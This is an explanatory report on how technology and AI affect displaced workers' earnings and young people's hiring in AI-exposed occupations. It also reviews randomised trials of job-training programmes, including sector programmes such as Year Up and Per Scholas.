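Age and schooling are also poor predictors of who will need help. In *The Heterogeneous Earnings Impact of Job Loss Across Workers, Establishments, and Markets*, Athey, Simon and colleagues (2026) used machine learning to estimate how earnings losses vary among displaced Swedish workers. They found as much variation within groups of the same age and schooling as between them. Industry and the local labour market explained a substantial part of the differences between workplaces. Losses were largest among workers who were already vulnerable, which is consistent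 with the heavy losses of low earners in declining occupations.

### How skills lose their value

Skill depreciation is a fall in the market value of a skill, caused by disuse or lower demand. Skilled window-glass blowers experienced it in the early 1900s, when a machine for blowing large cylinders of glass meant that manufacturers could replace them with machine operators. *Technology, Vintage-Specific Human Capital, and Labor Displacement* (Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2021) reports that many hand workshops had closed by 1905 and blowers' wages had fallen by 40 percent. The blowers were as skilled as before, but their skill was what economists call vintage-specific, meaning that it belonged to one generation of technology.

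Braxton and Taska (2023), in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, estimate that technological change accounts for 45 percent of the fall in earnings after job loss in the United States. They measured technological change by how many more online job advertisements in each occupation asked for computer or software skills in 2017 than in 2007, and compared this increase with displaced workers' earnings before and after they lost their jobs. According to a summary by the Stone Centre, *Technological change and the consequences of job loss*, people who left the most exposed occupations for other work had the larger losses.

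Their explanation begins with an occupation that starts to require a new skill. Employers offer higher pay in new jobs that use it, but existing workers can continue in their old jobs. Someone without the skill may lose nothing until their job ends. At that point they cannot get a new job in the same occupation and have to take one that pays less. Displaced workers as a group lose if

**share without the new skill > pay gain with it ÷ (pay gain with it + pay loss without it)**

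Suppose that displaced workers with the skill find jobs that pay 10 percent more than before, while those without it take jobs that pay 30 percent less. The group loses pay on average if more than a quarter lack the skill. If 40 percent lack it, the average loss is 6 percent, even though the other 60 percent earn more than before.

Displaced workers can be unable to re-enter an occupation even when it is not shrinking. In the study's *Online Appendix* (2022), Braxton and Taska report almost no relationship between the rise in an occupation's software requirements and changes in its share of employment. Pay in the occupations where these requirements rose most grew faster than elsewhere but also became more unequal. Architects had the largest increase, and the most affected occupations tended to employ older and more educated people. The 45 percent figure covers only computer and software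 skills, so it leaves out other changes in requirements.

Braxton and Taska compare their measure with an earlier one by the economists David Deming and Kadeem Noray, which tracks how quickly the skills required in each occupation change. Kogan and colleagues count Deming and Noray's 2020 study as research on vintage-specific skills. Where requirements change quickly, even newly learned skills may soon be out of date, which also limits how long a retraining course can help.

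### Patents and individual earnings

Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2023) provide more direct evidence on individual technologies in *Technology and Labor Displacement*. They used the AI model GPT-4 to sort the tasks in each occupation into routine and non-routine ones, then compared descriptions of these tasks with the text of breakthrough patents. They treated a technology as labour-saving for an occupation if it resembled the routine tasks and as labour-augmenting if it resembled the non-routine ones. They followed workers' earnings in US Social Security records from 1978 to 2016, even when people changed employer or occupation.

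The table compares workers at the 90th percentile of exposure with those at the median. It shows the change in existing workers' earnings over the next five years and new entrants' pay relative to what similar existing workers used to earn.

| Group | Labour-saving technology | Labour-augmenting technology |
|---|---|---|
| Existing workers, on average | −2.2 to −2.9% | −1.0 to −1.7% |
| Existing workers aged 25 to 35 | Similar to older workers | Close to zero |
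| Best-paid 5 percent in the occupation and industry | Similar to other workers | −4.6% |
| New entrants | No clear effect | +2.4 to +4.1% |

Labour-saving technology reduced the earnings of both blue-collar and white-collar workers, with and without degrees. More than half of the effect came from workers who changed employer and whose earnings fell sharply, which suggests that many had lost their jobs. For comparison, average five-year earnings growth in the United States fell by 5.2 percentage points from peak to trough in the recession that began in 2007.

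As in Autor and colleagues' study of patents, labour-augmenting technology increased employment and total pay in the affected occupations, but existing workers still lost on average. Older and better-paid workers lost most, which would make sense if their high pay reflected mastery of the previous technology. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on labour-saving technology, because new entrants are hard to identify in the data and the loss for existing workers became statistically uncertain when Kogan and colleagues used earlier breakthroughs to test for cause and effect.

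The study also found that average pay in an occupation and industry exposed to labour-saving technology fell by only about 0.4 percent, while pay fell by more than 2 percent for the individuals who had been working there. The average probably fell less because some lower-paid workers left, which raised the average among those who remained. Workers in the same industry whose tasks did not resemble the new technology gained from it, because it raised the industry's productivity.

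### The Goldman Sachs study

In April 2026 the investment bank Goldman Sachs published research on Americans who lost jobs in occupations that technology was shrinking. The bank's economists Pierfrancesco Mei and Jessica Rindels used long-running surveys of more than 20,000 people, some born in the 1950s and 1960s and others in the 1980s. They identified the occupations with the steepest technology-driven job losses in each decade since 1980 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the 'scarring' effects*).

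Over the ten years after job loss, the real earnings of workers displaced from these occupations grew nearly 10 percentage points less than those of people who were never displaced, and 5 points less than those of workers displaced from other occupations. The 5-point gap is the better guide to the extra harm from technology because it excludes the harm that any job loss causes. Workers displaced by technology also took about a month longer to find a job, and many moved into more routine work that required fewer analytical and social skills.

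When workers were displaced by technology during a recession, the gap between them and other displaced workers grew by about three weeks of unemployment. The gaps in the risk of leaving the labour force and the risk of becoming unemployed again each grew by five percentage points.

People who took vocational or technical courses within three years had about two percentage points more wage growth over the decade and were ten percentage points less likely to return to unemployment. Wallace, in *Losing your job to AI doesn't just lead to unemployment*, quotes the economists' finding that retrained workers tended to move into jobs that required more advanced skills. However, these workers chose to retrain and may have been more motivated or had more savings than those who didn't, so the differences do not measure the courses' effect.

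The study comes from a bank, and its central result depends on how Mei and Rindels identified the occupations that technology was shrinking. A worker in one of these occupations may have lost their job for another reason, such as poor management. The result still agrees with Bana's on falling demand and with Braxton and Taska's on changing skills, even though all three studies used different methods.

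### Age and leaving the labour force

The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that about two-thirds of long-tenured displaced Americans were back in work in January 2026 and about one in six were outside the labour force. Long-tenured displaced workers numbered 3.3 million, 746,000 more than in the previous survey, which covered 2021 to 2023. Another 4.1 million people lost jobs they had held for less than three years.

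Displaced workers who found new jobs often took a pay cut. Among those who had lost a full-time job and were working full-time again, about 49 percent earned at least as much as before, down from about 62 percent in the survey two years earlier. Re-employment rates differed little between occupational groups, ranging from 65.2 percent for service workers to 69.2 percent for sales and office workers. These groups are too broad to show what happened in a single shrinking occupation.

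Age made a much larger difference to re-employment, but studies of earnings disagree about its importance:

| Evidence | Difference by age |
|---|---|
| US displacement survey, 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics) | Back in work: 72.9% at 25–54, 57.3% at 55–64, 38.6% at 65 and over |
| Pennsylvania layoffs (Jacobson and colleagues) | Earnings losses depend only slightly on age |
| Swedish occupational decline (Edin and colleagues) | Earnings losses similar for people aged 25–36 and 37–48 in 1985, smaller for those aged 49–60 |
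| Labour-saving patents (Kogan and colleagues) | No clear difference |
| Labour-augmenting patents (Kogan and colleagues) | Losses at ages 35–55, none at 25–35 |
| US technological displacement (Lichtenberg on Goldman Sachs) | Younger workers' losses about half as large as those of others |

Some of these differences are due to when workers retired. Swedes aged 49 to 60 in 1985 lost less mainly because most of them retired before their occupations had shrunk much. Those aged 37 to 48 lost four to eight months of work, about half of it because they retired slightly earlier. Some displaced older Americans may also have been content to retire. The clearest disadvantages of age are still that older workers have more trouble getting back to work at all and that experienced workers lose their pay advantage when the technology changes.

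Exit rates can also vary greatly from one survey to the next. Among displaced men aged 55 to 64, the share outside the labour force was 19.6 percent in January 2026, 17 percentage points lower than two years earlier. The 8 percent rate of permanent exit that Levy Yeyati used for slow automation comes from the earlier survey, so it may partly reflect an unusual year.

### Public help in the background

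None of these studies shows how displaced workers would fare without public support. Sweden spent heavily on helping unemployed people during the period Edin and colleagues studied, and its unions generally accepted new technology because they expected the state to help displaced workers find jobs. Some evidence suggests that Swedish retraining programmes raised earnings, so they may partly explain why the average loss was small. The lowest earners lost considerably more, even with this help.

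In an earlier version of the study, Edin and colleagues also analysed American survey data and found similarly modest average losses from occupational decline, though they estimated them less precisely. Swedish policy is therefore unlikely to fully explain the small losses in Sweden. But American workers also had some public support, including unemployment benefits and federally funded training, so the comparison is between different amounts of support. It also can't separate the effect of support from other differences between the two countries, such as how employers set wages and how easily they can dismiss people.

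## Employment data since 2022 and forecasts of AI's reach

Swedish registers track people's careers over 28 years, but generative AI, which writes text and computer code on request, came into wide use only after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Economists have so far found no wave of layoffs in the occupations it affects most. Several have found that American employers are hiring fewer young people in those occupations, but they disagree about how much of this is due to AI.

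### Fewer young people in exposed occupations

The best-known evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from the US payroll company ADP. The August 2026 version covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at a fixed set of firms. The paper sorts occupations into five groups by AI exposure, the share of their tasks that AI can do or that people use it for. High exposure doesn't by itself mean job loss.

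Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10 percent even in the exposed occupations.

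By the same measure, the shortfall a year earlier was 15 percent. The first version of the study gave 13 percent, but that figure was adjusted for changes at each firm, so comparing it with 19 percent exaggerates how fast the gap has grown.

The gap comes from hiring, because young workers' chances of leaving or losing their jobs have fallen since 2022 at least as much in exposed occupations as in others. Using records of conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers' employment fell where people mostly hand tasks over to the AI. Where people mostly use it to support their own work, young workers' employment did not fall, and employment of workers over 40 rose slightly. Kogan and colleagues found almost the reverse for earlier labour-augmenting technologies, which hurt older workers most, although they measured earnings rather than employment.

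National figures also show slow hiring. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, two American organisations that study work. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The report puts white-collar employment 1.5 million below its pre-pandemic trend and attributes the gap to slower hiring, not layoffs. Its researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap.

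### Longer searches for work

*Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, found that unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among young workers. This happened because unemployed people took longer to find jobs, not because workers lost jobs at a faster rate. In Levy Yeyati's model, the queue for new work grows because layoffs surge. Kaymak's result suggests that it can also grow without extra layoffs, if employers hire less.

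Borovičková and Macaluso (2026), in *Aggregate or Structural?*, estimate how much of the slowdown is specific to AI. Between July 2023 and March 2026, the monthly chance of leaving unemployment fell most for unemployed Americans with steady work histories in occupations exposed to AI. Before 2023, steady workers' chances had risen and fallen almost together in more and less exposed occupations, except in the early 2000s, when personal computers were spreading.

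But steady workers from exposed occupations make up a small share of the unemployed and account for at most about a third of the total fall, while less exposed workers account for roughly half. Most of the slowdown therefore has a broader cause, and Borovičková and Macaluso warn that retraining aimed at AI-exposed occupations would not reach the people affected by the slowdown.

Other researchers disagree about where the difficulty lies. In January 2026, economists at the Dallas Fed found that young people's employment in exposed occupations had fallen mainly because fewer of them moved straight into a job from outside the labour force, as many school leavers and graduates do, and not mainly because unemployed people were slow to find work. A policy brief from SIEPR, an economic research institute at Stanford, reports that unemployment was rising in the most exposed occupations but no faster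 than in the least exposed. Timing may explain part of the conflict with Kaymak's study, which is ten months newer than the Dallas one. Small samples may explain more of it, since the monthly household survey that produces the US unemployment rate contains few people of any one age in any one occupation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the survey very noisy when they tried to repeat their analysis with it.

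### Rival explanations

In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), Harvard economist David Deming objects that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT was released, and suggests remote work is a more likely cause. The same article reports a New York Fed analysis which found that companies were less likely to hire recent graduates for jobs that people can do remotely, and that AI did not explain the rise in young people's unemployment.

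The objection about timing is partly right. During the pandemic, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed, and since mid-2020 it has fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of the fall had reversed the boom by November 2022, and the other 17 came afterwards. If the end of the boom were the only cause, the fall should have stopped then.

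Remote work explains less in the payroll data than in the New York Fed's analysis. The gap between the most and least exposed occupations is about 18 points unadjusted and 15 after adjusting for remote work. It also appears among jobs that must be done on site, such as bank teller and receptionist. Interest rates, which rose sharply in 2022, barely change the estimate.

Education is harder to rule out as an explanation for the gap. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap halves to about 9 points. When they adjust for education, interest rates and remote work together, it is 8 points and could plausibly be due to chance. If, for example, the pandemic damaged students' learning, the unadjusted gap overstates AI's effect. But if AI is best at the textbook knowledge that degrees teach, adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect.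 The data cannot distinguish between these possibilities, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap.

The size of the gap may also be specific to ADP's customers, which are larger than the average firm. From 2022 to 2024, the gap was 13 points in the payroll data but only 2 points, within the margin of error, in the American Community Survey, a large national survey. Some of the young workers missing from the payroll data may have gone to smaller firms. The two sources agree closely in professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points, and differ most in education, health and public administration. The evidence for a real change is therefore strongest in office work, and the data don't support applying the 19 percent figure to the whole economy.

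### Studies that find little effect

An analysis published by the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, on 14 October 2026 found no connection between its measures of AI use and either employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). This is compatible with a large gap among the young, because a change confined to them could easily go unnoticed in national totals. People aged 22 to 25 hold less than a tenth of the jobs in the payroll sample, and about 57 percent of those jobs were in exposed occupations in 2022. A shortfall of 21 percent of the starting level in those occupations is therefore less than 1.2 percent of all jobs, even before subtracting the young people who found other work.

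In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) studied the group that ought to be most vulnerable. They chose the summer of 2026 because they thought AI might by then be used widely enough at work to affect new graduates. Using the monthly household survey, they compared graduates aged 22 to 25 with the same group in earlier summers, with older graduates and with young people without a degree. Unemployment among the recent graduates did not rise significantly by any of these comparisons. Including people who wanted a job but were not looking for one made the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but there was still no significant rise.

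Fairlie and Wu's study counts a graduate who hoped to become a programmer but works in a café as employed, whereas in the payroll data the same graduate is missing from an exposed occupation. Their sample excludes graduates who returned to university. The results also depend on which earlier summers are used for comparison. If AI had already reduced hiring in 2024 and 2025, then 2026 would look normal beside them.

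The Economic Policy Institute, a US think tank, makes a related argument against AI as the main cause. Its *Class of 2026* points out that unemployment has risen for young people with and without degrees, although graduates are much more likely to work in occupations exposed to AI. That fits a general slowdown, but it would also fit the ripple effects in the task model, in which graduates who cannot find office work compete for other jobs.

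The most precise null result comes from Denmark, where Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, linked surveys about AI chatbots to official records of pay and hours. Most employers in exposed occupations had introduced chatbots in some form, and workers reported that they were more productive. Two years after ChatGPT's release, however, earnings and hours had stayed the same for both individuals and whole workplaces, and Humlum and Vestergaard could rule out effects larger than 2 percent. Workers did take on new tasks, such as overseeing AI, and some chatbot users moved into better-paid occupations, but too few to raise average earnings.

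The Danish result also holds in early-career jobs, so age alone cannot explain why it differs from the American payroll data. But the Danish data run only to late 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release, and the American gap has widened since then. Comparing people and firms that use chatbots with those that do not will also miss any effect shared by both groups, such as a general reluctance to hire beginners.

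| Study | People | Outcome | What counts as exposure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Americans aged 22–25 at ADP's customers | Number of jobs | Tasks that AI could do | 19% shortfall |
| Kaymak | American workers, by occupation | Unemployment | Tasks that AI could do | Larger rise, from longer searches |
| Fairlie and Wu | Recent US graduates aged 22–25 | Unemployment | Summer of 2026 against earlier summers | No significant rise |
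| Humlum and Vestergaard | Danish workers and workplaces | Earnings and hours | Reported adoption of chatbots | No effect above 2% after two years |

The studies' findings conflict less than their headlines suggest. Hiring for particular jobs can fall while earnings hold steady for people already in them and graduate unemployment stays normal because graduates settle for other work. However, Kaymak and SIEPR contradict each other on whether unemployment has risen faster in occupations exposed to AI.

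### Programmers, customer-service agents and economists

Early-career employment has fallen in software development, where AI improved very quickly. On one set of software engineering problems, the share that AI could solve rose from 4.4 percent in 2023 to 71.7 percent in 2024. But other causes are especially hard to rule out in this occupation, because technology firms had hired heavily during the pandemic and a US tax change in 2022 stopped companies from deducting software development costs immediately. Brynjolfsson and colleagues show that the gap for young workers remains when they leave out computer occupations or technology firms. This supports their general finding, but it doesn't separate the effect of AI on programmers' employment from the effects of the tax change and earlier over-hiring.

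Customer service has also lost young workers. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found that an AI assistant helped support agents resolve about 15 percent more problems an hour, with novices gaining most. If the number of problems stayed the same, an employer would need about 13 percent fewer agents. Better support might encourage more customers to get in touch, but probably not many more. Experience may also protect these workers less. In occupations where fewer than 30 percent of workers have a degree, the gap between more and less exposed jobs extends to workers up to age 30.

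Economists have begun to ask how AI will affect their own occupation. Jason Furman, a former chair of the US president's Council of Economic Advisers, estimated that ten people with AI could do much of the analysis that the council had employed about 35 staff to do, EconoTimes reports. He considers meetings, testimony and persuasion much harder to automate. Casey Mulligan, a former economist at the council, said that AI tools built for two federal offices had increased demand for economists. These are opinions and anecdotes, but they illustrate how AI could reduce staffing in some offices while increasing it in others.

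At the current pace, none of these occupations is close to disappearing. Young people's employment in exposed occupations fell 11 percent in three years and seven months, or about 3.2 percent a year, and at that rate it would take about 21 years to halve. White-collar employment as a whole has fallen by only about 2 percent since April 2023. Telephone operators lost their jobs far faster when their city switched to dialling. However, this projection assumes a steady decline, while AI keeps improving and employment can drop suddenly when machines take over an occupation's last few tasks.

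### Which workers could adapt

Exposure to AI matters less to people who could manage a job change. In *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (2026), Manning and Aguirre rated workers' capacity to adapt in 356 occupations, based on their savings, age, transferable skills and the number of jobs where they live. About 37.1 million Americans work in the most exposed quarter of occupations. Of these, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-average capacity to adapt, which makes sense because exposed office jobs tend to pay well and to be in cities.

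Another 6.1 million workers, or 4.2 percent of the workforce, are in occupations with high exposure to AI and low capacity to adapt. Most do clerical or administrative work. Women hold most of these jobs. In the payroll data, employment in the most exposed occupations has fallen more steeply for young women than for young men.

The ratings describe whole occupations, but people within an occupation differ widely. In Sweden, the lowest earners in each declining occupation lost far more than their colleagues, which a rating based on averages would not show. The ratings also measure how well someone might cope if displaced under present conditions. If AI reduced hiring in many kinds of office work at once, a bookkeeper with skills that transfer to other office jobs might not find one available.

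### Forecasts

In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction) when AI would outperform even very good professionals in every occupation that is not mainly physical. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median answers of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters, assuming that it happens this century.

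This is less reassuring than it sounds because the question sets a very demanding standard. AI could take over one occupation decades before it masters them all. Employers also don't need software that outperforms the best professionals if a cheaper system does an acceptable job.

In *Thoughts on AI's Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, the labour economist Guy Berger is reasonably confident that AI will not cause persistent mass unemployment, meaning unemployment at least as high as in 2009 to 2013 and lasting longer. But Berger expects many of the people affected to face lower wages and costly moves. Berger also expects change to take years, and probably decades, across the economy, though it could sometimes be fast in a single occupation.

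AI is improving fast enough to make any such forecast unreliable. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given score on AI tests has been falling about 13-fold a year. If the cost of replacing a worker fell as quickly, the $3,000 computing cost that capped the translator's pay in Restrepo's model would fall to about $230 within a year. But tests are easier than jobs. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees on any task. The difference between AI's progress on tests and its performance at work helps explain why AI can improve rapidly with little change in employment figures.

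### What four years can show about permanence

None of these studies can show that AI has permanently pushed anyone out of paid work. The payroll study counts people by age group rather than following the same people over time. Someone who was 22 in November 2022 has since turned 26 and left the youngest group, so the 19 percent shortfall reflects successive groups of young people who found it harder to get hired. It is not known whether the people employers turned away in 2023 have since built other careers. Four years is also a short time compared with earlier declines. In the close comparison of Swedish occupations, losses took five to ten years to appear.

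Most of the people affected so far never held the jobs in question, so they are not displaced workers. When telephone operators' work was automated, by contrast, the women already in the job lost most. The current pattern weakens the case for treating the data as early evidence of mass displacement. Young people who have not yet invested in an occupation lose little by choosing a different one, provided that other occupations are hiring.

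Experienced workers are safer while they keep their jobs, but those who lose one may face a longer search. They are also at greater risk of leaving the workforce permanently, though there is little sign of this yet. Borovičková and Macaluso count both finding a job and giving up the search as ways of leaving unemployment. If many experienced workers from exposed occupations had given up, their rate of leaving unemployment would have risen, but it has fallen faster than anyone else's, so most of them still seem to be looking for work.

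## Randomised trials of job training

The usual advice to displaced workers still looking for a job is to retrain. Employment rates among former trainees are poor evidence of whether retraining works. *AI labor displacement and the limits of worker retraining* (Jacobs, 2025) reports that in 2023, 70 percent of participants in the core US federal workforce programmes had jobs in the second and fourth quarters after leaving. Many of them would have found work anyway, and people who sign up for help may be more determined than those who don't. A randomised trial addresses both problems by using a lottery to offer places.

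### What a lottery establishes

When a lottery decides who is offered training, winners and losers differ only by the offer and by chance. The two groups should have similar determination, health and luck with past employers on average, even though no register records these. If 62 percent of winners and 59.5 percent of losers are working two years later, the best estimate is that the offer raised employment by 2.5 percentage points.

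Chance can still distort the result. With 1,000 people in each group, the margin of error on that estimate is about four points, so the trial could easily miss a real gain. A trial would need about 12,000 people in total for an 80 percent chance of detecting it. Few trials are that large, so reviews combine the results of many.

The offer of a place usually has a smaller average effect than attending a course, because some winners never turn up and some losers find similar training elsewhere. If the offer changes earnings only by changing who attends, then

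**effect of attending = effect of the offer ÷ (share of winners who attend − share of losers who find similar training)**

Suppose the offer raises average earnings by $1,000 a year, 70 percent of winners attend, and 20 percent of losers find a similar course. The offer changes attendance for 50 people in 100, so attending raises their earnings by an average of $2,000. Comparing only the winners who attend with the losers would bring back the original problem, since people who turn up differ from people who don't. The effect of the offer matters more to a government, which can fund places but can't make people complete courses. A worker deciding whether to enrol needs to know the effect of attending.

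### The average programme

In August 2026, the AI company Anthropic published *An Evidence Review of Worker Retraining*, by David Roodman, an independent researcher, and Maxim Massenkoff, an Anthropic economist. The review combines 56 randomised US studies. According to Anthropic, offering someone a training place costs about $13,000 and on average raises their chance of being employed by two to three percentage points and their yearly earnings by roughly $1,000. Anthropic has a commercial interest in how governments respond to job losses from AI, but the review casts doubt on retraining, which the company describes as the most popular policy option for addressing them.

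Press accounts give slightly lower figures, though the gain is small by either set. Fain (2026), in *No-Regrets Bets*, an article on the news site Work Shift, puts the average gains at about two percentage points in employment and $800 a year in earnings. The employment figures may differ because they cover different periods. The Stochastic Parrot's *The Programs That Work Screen Out Four in Five Applicants* (2026), an article from an automated news site, gives a gain of 2.8 points in the second year and 1.7 points in years three to five for programmes that consist mainly of training. The period covered would not explain the difference in earnings, but rounding might, since $800 is "roughly $1,000" to the nearest thousand.

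Whether the gain justifies the cost depends on how long it lasts. The table adds up the yearly gains, discounting later ones by 3 percent a year.

| Years the gain lasts | Total at $800 a year | Total at $1,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $3,700 | $4,600 |
| 10 | $6,800 | $8,500 |
| 20 | $11,900 | $14,900 |
| 30 | $15,700 | $19,600 |

A gain of $1,000 a year takes about 17 years to cover the $13,000 cost, and a gain of $800 takes about 23. A trainee aged 25 has enough working years left for this, but one aged 55 who retires at 65 does not. These figures assume that the gain stays constant, whereas the employment effect seems to shrink after the second year. The Stochastic Parrot reports the review's estimate of a $14,146 lifetime gain after discounting, which is close to the cost and fits Anthropic's statement that programmes roughly break even overall. The government recovers more than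 half of its spending through higher tax revenue and lower benefit payments, so the net cost to taxpayers is less than $6,500 a place.

Many Americans lost 20 percent of their pay after mass layoffs. For someone who had earned $40,000, an extra $1,000 a year would make up only one-eighth of that loss.

### Trials of federal programmes

The United States began training workers on a large scale because of automation. According to Jacobs, a 1962 law created a programme for people who lacked the skills for a changing economy, which trained 1.9 million people between 1963 and 1972. In 1982 Congress narrowed federal training to the most disadvantaged workers. The Workforce Investment Act (WIA) of 1998 then opened basic job-search help to everyone and kept a separate stream for people who had lost stable jobs.

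The WIA Gold Standard Evaluation is especially relevant to displaced workers because its participants included them. Between 2011 and 2013, researchers randomly assigned about 35,000 people who sought help in 28 local areas to one of three groups. The first group could use only basic services, such as job listings. The second could also get one-to-one counselling, and the third could get counselling and public funding for a course. Comparing the second and third groups shows the effect of offering training in addition to counselling.

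Jacobs reports that counselling improved employment and earnings, but that access to training had no positive effect on either within 30 months. The Roosevelt Institute's *Lessons from Employer Power and Employee Skills* likewise describes the effects of federal training after 30 months as small.

Jacobs nevertheless calls the evidence inconclusive, and the design of the trial helps explain why. People without access to WIA funding could pay for courses in other ways, and many people with access did not use it. If the offer of funding put only 10 more people in 100 through a course, and the course raised their earnings by $3,000 a year, average earnings would rise by $300 a year, which even a large trial could miss. Thirty months is also short for people who spend the first year studying instead of earning.

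Participation in a federal programme is also a poor measure of whether someone received training. According to Barnow and Smith, only 46.6 percent of adults who left WIA between 2002 and 2005 had received classroom training, and the share ranged from 14 to 96 percent across states. A programme's weak average result may partly reflect how few participants took a course.

The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank critical of these programmes, reports in *Federal Job Training Fails Again* that the 1998 law required an evaluation by 2005, but the government did not award the contract for the trial until President Bush was preparing to leave office. The 30-month results were due in 2017, after Congress had replaced the law. In the fast scenario of Levy Yeyati's model, AI adoption rises from 10 to 90 percent of its final level in 4.4 years. A trial that slow would be of little use to workers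 displaced in that period.

Job Corps, a federal residential programme for disadvantaged young people, also had little effect overall. The Roosevelt Institute reports no detectable effect on most trainees after four years, although one study found that those aged 20 to 24 earned 7.3 percent more in the long run. The programme may suit slightly older trainees, but a subgroup result like this can also arise by chance. If a programme has no effect and researchers test three age groups, there is about a 14 percent chance that at least one will show a statistically significant effect, positive or negative. Straight Talk on Evidence, a website that reviews social research, criticised the long-term Job Corps paper for highlighting a favourable subgroup in its abstract while omitting the main result, which was not statistically significant.

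### Why some sector programmes do better

A sector programme trains people for jobs in one growing industry. Staff first screen applicants for basic skills and motivation. Employers help decide what the course teaches, and staff help trainees find jobs and often stay in touch after they start work. Work Shift reports that a few of these programmes have raised pay by $5,000 to $10,000 a year, and that the review singled out Year Up, Project QUEST and Per Scholas.

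Year Up offers a full-time, year-long course in fields such as information technology and financial services. Arnold Ventures' *Evidence Summary for Year Up's Original Model* (2026) describes a trial of 2,544 low-income people aged 18 to 24 at eight urban sites. All had finished high school or an equivalent, and none was working or studying full time. Those offered a place later earned roughly $7,000 to $8,000 a year more than those not offered one. The programme cost about $28,000 per participant, more than twice the average for job training, but gains of that size would cover this in about four years.

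Project QUEST, in San Antonio, Texas, supports adults through community college courses, mainly in health care. In a trial of about 400 applicants, those offered a place were earning about $5,000 a year more by the sixth year than those who were not. This estimate is rough because the trial was small. If individual earnings typically vary by $20,000 around the average, the margin of error is about $4,000, so the true gain could be anywhere from $1,000 to $9,000.

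Per Scholas, which began in New York, trains people for technical support jobs in about 15 weeks. Researchers have tested it in two separate randomised evaluations and found good results in both, so its success is unlikely to be due to luck.

*Sectoral employment programs as a path to quality jobs* (2022), published by J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials, summarises an academic review of these programmes. Much of the earnings gain comes from moving people into better-paid industries and occupations rather than from raising employment. General training programmes may therefore do less well partly because they prepare people for jobs that pay little more than those they could already get.

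Per Scholas and three other programmes accept about one applicant in five, according to the Stochastic Parrot, so their trial results apply only to the kind of people who pass screening. Screening does not bias the trials, because the lottery takes place afterwards and both winners and losers have passed. If a programme raises the earnings of those it accepts by $5,000 and does nothing for the other four in five, the average gain per applicant is $1,000, the same as the gain per place in ordinary training. The programme achieves this with far fewer places, so it can be a much better use of money.

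Screening could also increase how much participants gain from the programme. An employer who trusts the programme to send only capable people may hire graduates without the usual experience or credentials. If the programme relaxed its standards, it could lose that trust, and even applicants who would have met the old standards might gain less. The trials test the programme as a whole, so they cannot establish how much each part contributes.

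### Copies that failed

Other organisations have often failed to reproduce these results. The best-known example is the Center for Employment Training (CET) in San Jose, California. It did so well in early trials that the federal government paid to replicate it elsewhere. According to the Stochastic Parrot, the replication failed at every site.

Roodman and Massenkoff's explanation, according to Work Shift, is that a programme can take years to build relationships with employers and learn to track local demand for skills. A new site can copy the timetable and teaching materials in a few months, but local employers have no reason yet to trust its graduates. AEI's *Expanding economic opportunities through evidence based sector training* summarises work by Hendra, Schaberg and Orrell, who emphasise close adherence to the original model and stable, flexible funding. But a site that follows the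 original too closely may train people for jobs that its region doesn't have.

Chance could explain some of the disappointing results when programmes are copied. If many programmes have the same modest effect, a few will look outstanding by luck, and funders will copy those few. The copies will then do worse on average, even if staff reproduce the originals perfectly. But this doesn't explain why Per Scholas did well twice.

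Governments also struggle to maintain results when they train many people. VoxDev, a development economics website, compares five experimental evaluations of government vocational programmes that each trained at least 5,000 people in a year. The programmes raised employment by two percentage points or less, compared with an average of 4.0 points across a wider set of studies. Small programmes, often run by charities, can more easily maintain teaching quality and meet employers' needs.

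Evidence from the United States has a similar weakness. *What Works at Scale?*, a review of recent randomised trials, found that most programmes were small, were tested on people who were not a random sample of those they aimed to help, and operated mainly in the largest cities. A displaced clerk in a small town may have no comparable programme nearby, and the town may have too few employers to support one.

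Rapid automation could affect far more people. Manning and Aguirre counted 6.1 million Americans in occupations with high exposure to AI and low capacity to adapt. Offering each of them an average training place would cost about $79 billion. If they all lost their jobs and training had its usual effect, it would put between 120,000 and 180,000 more of them in work. Others would earn more in the jobs they found, but Roodman and Massenkoff conclude that effects of this size would not "leave a dent in a persistently high unemployment rate". They recommend quickly expanding one of the best programmes for a specific group of workers and measuring the results, so that governments know more before a crisis.

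### Trainees and displaced workers

Most people in these trials were young or had low incomes, and few resembled a translator or claims specialist who has spent twenty years in one occupation. Work Shift reports that participants trained for jobs such as nursing aide, IT support technician and welder, usually for about six months. The review left out apprenticeships and community colleges, so its average does not cover every kind of retraining.

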